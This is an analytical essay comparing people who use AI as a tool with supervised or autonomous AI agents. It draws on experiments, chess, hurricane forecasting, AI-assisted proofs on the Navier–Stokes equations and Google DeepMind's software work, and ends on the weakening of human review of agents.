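This experiment is close to Grace's comparison, because the same model pipeline serves as a tool in one case and makes every decision itself in another. People who used it as a tool earned about 11% more than it earned alone. The supervised agent, which people guided occasionally, did no better than the model alone.

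Participants helped most when the model got the situation wrong. It sometimes kept counting a lost delivery as stock on its way, and participants noticed and ordered more. They also changed its orders after sudden jumps in demand. But the average individual's estimated gain over the better of that person alone and the model alone was clearly above zero in only one of the three games. The main results use Gemini 3 Flash, a fast and fairly small model. Baek and colleagues say that stronger models or better ways of giving guidance could narrow or reverse the advantage of keeping the person in charge. A stronger model might also detect more of the lost deliveries itself.

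The AgentDS competition had much longer tasks. Over ten days in October 2025, 29 teams worked on 17 prediction problems from fields such as insurance and healthcare, using any AI tools they liked. The organisers later gave the problems to three agents that ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a newer model than the teams had. The best agent scored 0.510 on a scale based on rank, which would have put it ninth, while the best team scored 0.860. Strong teams often worked out for themselves what was wrong with a solution, then had AI code the fix. In healthcare, for instance, they compared patients' vital signs with medically normal ranges, which were not in the data.

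This result is hard to use because each agent had ten minutes per problem, or less than three hours in all, while the teams had ten days. The organisers had also designed the problems so that standard methods would do poorly. Yet the agent finished behind only eight teams, partly because a team scored zero on any problem it skipped. The result shows that good teams with ten days beat an agent with less than three hours, but not how the agent would have done with ten days. Some teams also directed coding agents, so they were supervising agents rather than working only with non-agentic tools.

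Khosravi and Huo contrast their clinical results with a coding benchmark on which people using AI outperformed both people alone and AI alone. In *CentaurEval*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) gave 45 students and recent graduates programming tasks with a one-hour limit. Participants solved 17 of 90 tasks (18.89%) unaided and 28 of 90 (31.11%) with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that can also work as an agent. Copilot alone, running Claude Sonnet 4, solved 3 of 450 versions of the tasks (0.67%).

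The agent scored so low because the researchers chose tasks that agents could not do. They kept a type of task only if a standard model solved at most 5% of the examples and no leading model solved more than 10%. The tasks had vague requirements, diagrams or poorly documented old code, all of which programmers encounter in their work. The benchmark shows that people could help a great deal with tasks that agents failed in July 2025, but it doesn't show how common such tasks are. The researchers acknowledge that newer agents may solve some of the tasks without help.

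Newer models have since overtaken those behind all three results. GPT-6 Astra, for example, was already extracting the data for AutoAnalysis in October 2026. People using AI tools would also benefit from newer models, so the results would not necessarily reverse. The coding result is the most likely to reverse, because an agent that started below 1% has far more room to improve than the people who used it.

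### Long tasks and equal models

Most of this evidence comes from short tasks. A typical persuasion conversation lasted 14 minutes, the coding tasks took an hour at most, and a clinical read is a single judgement. Such short tasks barely test Grace's prediction that the gap is smallest on large one-off projects. The only competition that lasted for days gave that time to the people but not to the AI.

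The AI in the clinical studies was also a classifier, which returns a probability but doesn't plan or act. Comparing it with a clinician therefore shows how well people use advice, but not how much they lose by stepping in at every stage of a long job. The inventory game involves a series of decisions and tests the same model as both an adviser and an agent, but its score doesn't account for how long the participants took. The coding benchmark also used the same model with and without people, but those people could use it as an agent as well as for answers.

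Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that most benchmarks compare AI alone with people alone, partly because recruiting and measuring human participants is slow and expensive. They suggest using simulated users for early tests and real people for systems close to release, but warn that simulated users probably show too little bias and fatigue, which are likely to affect when people overrule a model.

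A direct test would compare people using a model with the same model working alone as an agent, on the same long project and with the same deadline. The people would use the model only for answers and carry out every step themselves. The AgentDS problems are public and would be suitable, provided that the agent also got ten days.

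## Fields where both arrangements have been used

Chess players, weather forecasters, mathematicians and programmers have all used AI tools while other AI systems did similar work with less human help. Much of this work lasts longer than the tasks in most experiments, and some of it involves the best people and systems available. But nobody assigned the arrangements at random, so a difference in talent, computing power or aims can look like an effect of the arrangement.

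### Chess

A chess engine is a program that searches for the best move. A person can use it as a tool, studying its suggestions before deciding what to play, or it can play its own moves without a person choosing them. The same engine can be used both ways, so chess closely matches Grace's comparison.

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. A year later Kasparov played a match of "advanced chess", in which both players could consult a computer. According to *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, grandmasters in such games at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the engine to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, players who weren't grandmasters left most of the play to engines, but still added a lot by picking among the moves that several engines suggested. In 2005, two American amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any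 mix of people and engines, against teams that included grandmasters.

According to the essay, wins from about 2007 came increasingly from human mistakes that the opposing engine could exploit, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now mainly prepare openings, looking for new moves that their engine can study in advance. As with the clinicians who overruled a good model, a person who overrules an engine has to be right more often to improve on its play as the engine gets stronger.

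Correspondence chess gives players days for each move, and its international federation allows engines. The great majority of games in its top events now end in draws, which limits how much anyone's contribution can be worth. Chess ratings turn a lead of d points into an expected score, with a draw counting as half a win:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

If a player won 5% of games through preparation and drew the rest, they would score 52.5%, which corresponds to a lead of only 17 rating points. Using a worse engine can make a much larger difference. In 2017, Google DeepMind's AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, a leading engine, and won 28 with no losses, a score of 64%, which corresponds to a lead of 100 points. Critics objected to Stockfish's settings, but a person relying on Stockfish would probably have lost that match too. Stockfish added its own neural network in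 2020. The delay before tools caught up therefore mattered more than whether a person or an engine chose each move.

Chess supports Grace on the size of the gap between an engine playing alone and a person using one, although people often cite it against her because the human now adds so little. An unaided grandmaster loses nearly every game to a top engine, but a player who copies the engine's moves does as well as the engine, except in very fast chess. If copying a move takes two seconds, forty moves take 80 seconds, and a player with one minute for the whole game runs out of time.

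The tournament results are weaker evidence about what people added. Teams chose their own engines, hardware and openings, so a winning team may simply have had better computers. In correspondence chess, nearly everyone has an engine, and there is no separate group of engines playing without people to compare them with.

### Hurricane forecasting

The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025, as Agence France-Presse reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026). Its forecasters compare many models and then issue an official forecast of a storm's track and strength. Scoring the official forecast against a single model's raw output shows how much more or less accurate people with tools are than the tool alone. This comparison doesn't test an AI agent, because the model only makes predictions, and people decide on warnings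 and evacuations.

Google DeepMind's model had the most accurate track forecasts of the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season, and the official forecast came second, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), by the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry, reports that the model kept its lead through September 6, 2026, across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. Its five-day track errors were up to 30% smaller than the official forecast's.

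Forecasters had the model's output and could have copied it, so lack of access to AI does not explain the shortfall. Part of the shortfall is deliberate. A model's forecast can swing back and forth every six or twelve hours, while officials deciding on an evacuation need a steady one. Lowry writes that the centre knowingly gives up some accuracy for consistency.

Suppose the model moves a storm's predicted position 100 miles east, and forecasters keep the official forecast consistent by closing only half the distance to the model at each update. The official forecast is still 50 miles behind the model after the first update and 25 miles behind after the second. If the shift was real, this lag adds error. If the model moves back after six hours, the official forecast has moved only 50 miles in the wrong direction instead of 100.

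Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September 2026, shows why average error is an incomplete measure. DeepMind's model had the lowest track error for the storm, but its forecasts changed repeatedly before settling on an eastward shift. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre who compiled the figures, thought the official forecast had reached the right track sooner and more steadily.

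The model and the official forecast predicted storm strength about equally well. An automatic blend of leading models, which corrects their known biases, did better than both. Forecasters also weigh models against one another, but in this case a formula did it better.

Choosing the best model after the storms have passed also overstates its advantage. Before Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in October 2025, forecasts differed and one model was exactly right, according to Michigan Public's *As the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season ends* (2025). To benefit, a forecaster would have had to know beforehand which model to trust. But DeepMind's model has led for two seasons, which is unlikely to be luck, so forecasters now have good reason to give it more weight.

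The tool also improved a great deal. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, a gain equal to about a decade of progress in the field. Experts from the hurricane centre helped to develop the model, which outperforms the centre's forecasters on a measure that leaves out part of their job.

### Mathematics

Grace expected tool AI to do most large one-off work, including advanced science. Mathematics has become the best test of that prediction, because AI systems have solved some of its hardest problems and a computer can check the results. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, software verifies every logical step.

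The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for settling whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. A blowup under a smooth outside force is enough to settle the official problem, although many mathematicians also wanted to know what happens with no force. The Euler equations describe the simpler case of a fluid without viscosity, or internal friction.

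On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof of blowup for the Navier–Stokes equations with a smooth force. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started work. Another model then took 17 hours to write and verify the proof in Lean.

OpenAI's staff chose the problems and told separate groups of agents to prove or disprove particular versions of them. Nearly 100 agents solved one of the easier problems, blowup for the Euler equations with no outside force, in about 50 hours. The staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. Later, the staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*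 reports that Dan Roberts, an OpenAI researcher, compared the staff to a bumble bee carrying information between groups.

The agents were supervised, but only sparsely. They exchanged 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes. Spending ten seconds on each would take 7,500 hours, so 85 people would have had to read without a break for all 88 hours. Nobody could have run this search by approving each step. But people using non-agentic tools would try fewer ideas and choose them more carefully, so the number of messages does not show that they would have failed.

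The agents also built on human work. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years developing a way to create blowups by adding up infinitely many well-behaved layers. The force needed to drive the combined flow was too rough to meet the prize's official terms, and the remaining task was to make it smooth. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI relied heavily on this strategy. So did Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, who had just announced blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force.

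OpenAI had started its effort after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems. Such rumours help a team decide where to use its computing power. Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI benefited from the pair's unpublished work, some of which they had done with OpenAI's products. OpenAI says that neither its staff nor its agents saw the work. It said it was unlikely, but possible, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, OpenAI also says that Buckmaster's prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the model. Even by OpenAI's account, people redirected the agents along the way.

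Buckmaster and Alpöge also used AI for far more than answering questions. They used several models, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's models through Codex. Progress was slow for most of a year, but by August 22 they had verified their Euler proof in Lean. Quanta Magazine reports that Buckmaster called the first machine-written version Alpöge sent the most "horrendous" proof he had ever read. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) wrote on Mastodon that the pair had spent weeks reworking the "significant AI input" in the arguments.

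On November 20 the pair released a proof of Navier–Stokes blowup with no outside force. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) describes "heavy AI usage" and a strategy that experts had considered promising. A computer constructs an approximate solution that repeats itself at ever smaller scales, and a rigorous argument then shows that an exact solution lies nearby. Tao adds that people can follow the general strategy but the paper still needs a proper write-up. Since models wrote whole proofs and people reworked them afterwards, the pair were closer to supervising agents than to consulting a tool. It is unclear how many steps the models took between instructions.

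The two Navier–Stokes results don't show which approach was faster, because Buckmaster and Alpöge proved the version without a force, which OpenAI's agents had not. The Euler equations allow a closer comparison. OpenAI's agents found a blowup with no force in about 50 hours in early September. Buckmaster, Alpöge and Matei Coiculescu published their own proof on November 20, about ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement. But they were also working on Navier–Stokes during that period, and they took time to make their proof readable. They also knew that OpenAI had announced a solution. The ten weeks are therefore not a usable estimate of the difference in speed. AI also did much of the work on both sides.

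Speed matters less if the aim is to understand the result. *After Math* (Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede, 2026) distinguishes a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which gives mathematicians ideas they can use elsewhere. In the past nobody could produce a very complicated logical proof without grasping its main ideas, so the two usually came together. AI can now produce a logical proof that is not intelligible. Two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Brumfiel (2026) reported in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* that mathematicians had learned little from the solution.

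If mathematicians need three months to absorb a proof, cutting the search from four weeks to four days shortens the whole process by only about a fifth. Agents would then have a modest lead, roughly as Grace expects. But the delay disappears if nobody needs to understand the result. Alpöge also used an internal AI model to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a central claim about prime numbers and related objects, in a huge proof that exists only in Lean. Mathematicians can use such a theorem before they understand why it is true, once they have confirmed that the proof establishes the intended statement. They were still checking this one when Tao wrote about it, and he expected them to take some time to extract its ideas.

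Grace was therefore wrong, at least in these cases, about which kind of AI would do the most advanced mathematics. It is harder to say whether she was wrong about the size of the gap, because no comparable team tried the same problems with AI that only answered questions. Mathematics is also an unusually favourable field for agents, because they can check their own work in Lean and never wait for a clinical trial or a delivery of materials.

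### Software at Google DeepMind

In October 2026, Google DeepMind said that AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, from the news site Decrypt. Agents would be expected to replace human decisions early at AI companies, which can give software work to their own newest models. Google DeepMind had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, and its internal index of model capability had kept rising at a steady rate. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

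If every code change takes the same amount of time, agents do the unsupervised 12% instantly, and the other 88% takes as long as before, the whole job goes about 14% faster (1/0.88 ≈ 1.14). The true figure could be much higher or lower, because "steering" might mean a one-line request or a week of joint work. A change that a person steers in two minutes instead of writing in two hours still counts toward the 88%.

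Programming speed may also have little effect on AI progress. If researchers spend most of their time waiting for large training runs, faster coding helps them only slightly. The index could therefore have stayed steady despite a large gain in programming speed.

Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to give a different account in an interview published on November 29. *The News International* reported that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. Both accounts can be true, since AI can help a great deal while people still steer most changes. The later remark may also reflect newer models. But unlike the October figures, which are measurements, it is a judgement about causes from someone with a product to promote.

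Neither statement compares agents with programmers who use only non-agentic tools. Google DeepMind did not randomly assign some of its programmers to use chatbots while the rest supervised agents. Teams may also give agents the easiest changes, so agents might do worse on the other changes than on the unsupervised 12%.

### From tools to supervised agents

Mathematicians and programmers used to ask a model questions and work with its answers, but many now give it a task and check the result. People who use only non-agentic tools are becoming rare in both fields, which makes Grace's comparison harder to test. Hurricane forecasters still use only non-agentic tools.

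People switch to agents to save effort or money as well as to get better results, so a switch alone doesn't show that agents perform better. Suppose a programmer with a chatbot spends an hour on a change and gets it right 95% of the time. If supervising an agent takes ten minutes and gives a correct change 93% of the time, most firms will choose the agent because it saves labour, even though it performs slightly worse.

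The Navier–Stokes proof is the opposite case, since the agents were fast but expensive. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine. The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens (fragments of text) the agents wrote across all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. Navier–Stokes accounted for about 130 billion of these, or $6.5 million. The proof is evidence of what agents can do with a large budget, but little evidence of whether a typical research group would save money by using them.

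*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that agents produce more than people can meaningfully review, and that repeated requests for approval lead people to stop paying attention. It cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. An 88% rate of human involvement could therefore include many changes that a person barely read.

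The same paper reviews evidence that people lose skills they no longer practise. If a firm uses agents for years and then tests them against its programmers with chatbots, the programmers will be out of practice. The gap will be wider than it would have been with the same programmers before the switch, even if the agents have not improved.
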